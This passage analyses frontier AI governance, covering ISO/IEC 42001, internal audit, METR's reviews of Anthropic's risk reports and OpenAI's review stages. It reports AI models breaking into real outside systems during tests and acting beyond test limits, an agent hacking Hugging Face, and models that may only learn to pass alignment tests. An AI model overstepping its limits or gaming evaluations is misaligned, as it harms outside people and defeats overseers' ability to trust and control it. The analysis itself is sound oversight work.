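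Even with a written threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Similarly, the head of research in the example could accept their company's limit on hacking ability but argue that the tests had not shown the model to be above it.

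### Why Europe is writing another standard

The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. National standards bodies in 34 countries had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. This makes the standard easier to cite in European contracts and policies, but the European edition adopts the text "without any modification", so the clauses on roles are unchanged.

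It also does not turn the standard into a way to show compliance with the AI Act. The main difficulty, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), is that existing international standards mostly address risks to an organization's objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies have therefore drafted a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, to support the Act's requirements.

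ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, and lets the organization set its own objectives. A developer's head of research can therefore treat losing a month to competitors as a risk and weigh it against the danger of a cyberattack on people outside the company. If the company's objectives are mostly commercial, the lost month may seem the bigger problem.

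Defenders of the standard can point out that a company must take its assessment of the consequences for people and societies into account when it assesses its risks, so it has to consider people outside the company. This only partly answers the criticism, because the standard doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

The new European standard will not settle this for frontier developers because it is for providers of "high-risk" AI systems. That legal category is based mainly on a system's purpose and includes software that ranks job applicants. Frontier models fall under separate duties, which the code of practice covers. The Joint Research Centre's criticism therefore applies directly to the hiring company and only by analogy to its supplier. The analogy is strong, though, because most of the people a frontier model could harm have no connection with the developer.

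### Auditing the process, or judging the model?

Conformity with a management standard is mostly about process. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, an organization that conforms to the standard "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", which is a modest and sensible aim.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, values the work of outside evaluators but warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the substance. Companies do not make standardized, checkable claims about loss of control, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but the models may only have learned to do well on the tests.

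If she is right, better-trained auditors would help less than the critics of general standards suppose. Accountants broadly agree on what accurate accounts look like, and an auditor can learn this from them. There is no such agreement in AI safety, so an auditor who judged the testers' result would be joining a research dispute.

Process audits are useful even without a settled science of AI risk. An auditor can establish, for example, that the testers wanted to delay a launch and that the head of research knew but did not tell the chief executive. This would not prove the model dangerous, but the board would learn that the people who might know were not heard. However, a company that held a proper meeting and recorded every objection would pass the audit even if it then launched a dangerous model.

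### What internal audit could do

Schuett made a separate case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). He argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, that a developer may struggle to prevent harm once it has deployed a model, and that developers did not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. An internal audit team could find practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

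In the example, the head of testing could call the auditors on Thursday afternoon. The auditors could not stop the launch, because they do not make management decisions. But they could tell the chair of the board's audit committee before Wednesday, and the chair could ask the chief executive to wait.

Schuett also lists drawbacks of internal audit. Audits slow a company down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the results depend heavily on whether individual auditors can recognize ineffective practices. He concludes that internal audit might not be enough, but that developers should not skip such an obvious first step.

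The evidence supports following these documents as a first step, but not much more. The studies that Schuett cites in his article on the three lines link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to preventing and detecting fraud. Auditors who look for fraud know roughly what to look for, such as invoices for work that nobody did, but an auditor at a frontier developer may be looking for a test that the model has learned to pass, which nobody can yet be sure of recognizing.

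Others have proposed adding lines rather than strengthening the third. Arndorfer and Minto suggested a fourth line for banks, consisting of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with internal audit. Critics replied that more lines would overcomplicate the model. A fourth line looks more attractive for frontier developers, because a few outside organizations have much of the relevant expertise. METR's work on Anthropic shows what such a line could do and where a company can limit it.

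### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tested this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

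Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

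The review supports the critics of process-based conformity. The company had assessed the risk, documented the assessment, rated the result and described how it reviews models before internal use. An auditor checking only for these steps would have found them all. METR asked whether the reasoning was good enough, and mostly it was not, although the conclusion was probably correct. If the low risk depends on limited capabilities, it could disappear with the next model.

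Anthropic's paperwork helped METR's review because it set out the company's argument as a series of numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. Reviewers could therefore accept the claims about capabilities and doubt those about safeguards. If Anthropic had only stated that its models were safe, METR would have had much less to examine. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude. A model may well catch mistakes, but its review would not count as independent when the risk being assessed is its own misalignment.

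The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed going eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. Internal auditors routinely check whether controls still work, but they might not have found this gap, which may have been hard to see without technical knowledge.

METR had weaker terms for its review than an internal auditor would have under the IIA's model. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR did not change any of its conclusions, but an auditor would not satisfy the IIA if the chief executive could suppress its reports.

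METR had much more access for its work on automated research, published on 5 November, but readers saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable because publishing research secrets could itself increase the risk. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

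A board committee could solve part of this problem, because its members could read the full version without revealing anything to competitors. The EU code's detailed arrangement comes close by sending assurance to such a committee. But the directors would face the same difficulty as the experts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it.

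### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a harder test of the documents, because an activity meant to reduce risk led to real harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. An outside partner had built the test environments. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. As is normal in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

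*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the four models was an internal research model. A management system that covered only commercial products might have missed it.

The general documents do cover arrangements like these, since they all deal with suppliers and the partner was in effect a supplier. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that includes the control on suppliers needs a process to ensure that their products and services fit its own approach to responsible AI. An auditor could have asked Anthropic who was responsible for the partner's work. But no control in Annex A requires a company to confirm that a test environment is offline, so the auditor would have had to think to ask about that or rely on the company having written its own rule.

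Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' behavior: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It does not mention an unassigned role, so the incidents are not proof that a risk executive or an internal auditor would have prevented them. A risk executive might have asked for a check on the connection, or might have trusted the partner as everyone else did.

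The search for incidents is more informative about roles. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

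Preparing for METR's outside review uncovered transcripts that Anthropic's own first search had missed. This is a single case, and Anthropic might have found them later anyway. But it is direct evidence that outside assurance can help at a frontier developer, and the benefit came before METR had reviewed anything. A certification audit could bring the same kind of benefit if its scope included research and the auditors knew which records to ask for.

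Outside testing can itself create risks. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the limits of the test that affected real people and organizations. Under the three lines model, outside assurance providers examine risks, but here the examination created a risk that someone had to be responsible for managing. The institute no longer gives models internet access in these tests by default.

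### OpenAI's review before staff get a model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, adopted in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These rules apply almost exactly to the case of the hacking model, so the developer in that example could not treat Wednesday's launch as a routine software update. This improves on ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the company to decide whether giving a model to its own engineers counts as deployment.

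The rules also apply to training, and models now train without live internet access. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. This is a more concrete answer to "who can stop it?" than any of the four documents gives. The 35-second halt works only if the person on duty is allowed to order it without first asking someone who wants the run to continue.

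OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training based on rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that reviewers could examine, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those. OpenAI's safety cases would give outside reviewers some of the structured claims that Cotra finds missing, but not the settled methods for checking them.

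Who makes a decision matters as much as what they read before making it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. If the new reviews work the same way, the hacking model would go to the advisory group, which could recommend a delay. The chief executive could overrule the group, but the board committee would at least have a decision it could question.

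The framework also has the fixed thresholds that the general documents lack. If a model under development reaches the level that OpenAI calls "Critical", the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Its risk assessments apply to models that the company has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Under that wording, the assessment might cover the danger that an internal model escapes its engineers' control, but not the danger that an engineer uses it to attack someone. The voluntary framework would then provide the stronger protection for internal use.

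Anthropic has faced similar criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies. Calvin writes that Anthropic's legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, and that its revised scaling policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility. His argument is partly persuasive when models change this fast, but if a developer can change its limits whenever they become inconvenient, its risk executive and auditors have little to enforce.

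Staff also need to feel safe raising objections. After one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the program on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation into the hack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote to the advisory group and the board committee that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They said that until then staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that they no longer knew what was allowed.

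This is the researchers' side of a dispute with their former employer, and it does not show whether the company had good reason to dismiss them. Even if the company did, the fear they describe would matter, because OpenAI's reviews depend on people who know a model well and will report bad news about it. If the head of testing in the example were afraid for his job, he might describe Thursday's result as preliminary and not ask for a delay. The risk executive, the auditors and the board might then never learn that there was a decision to make.
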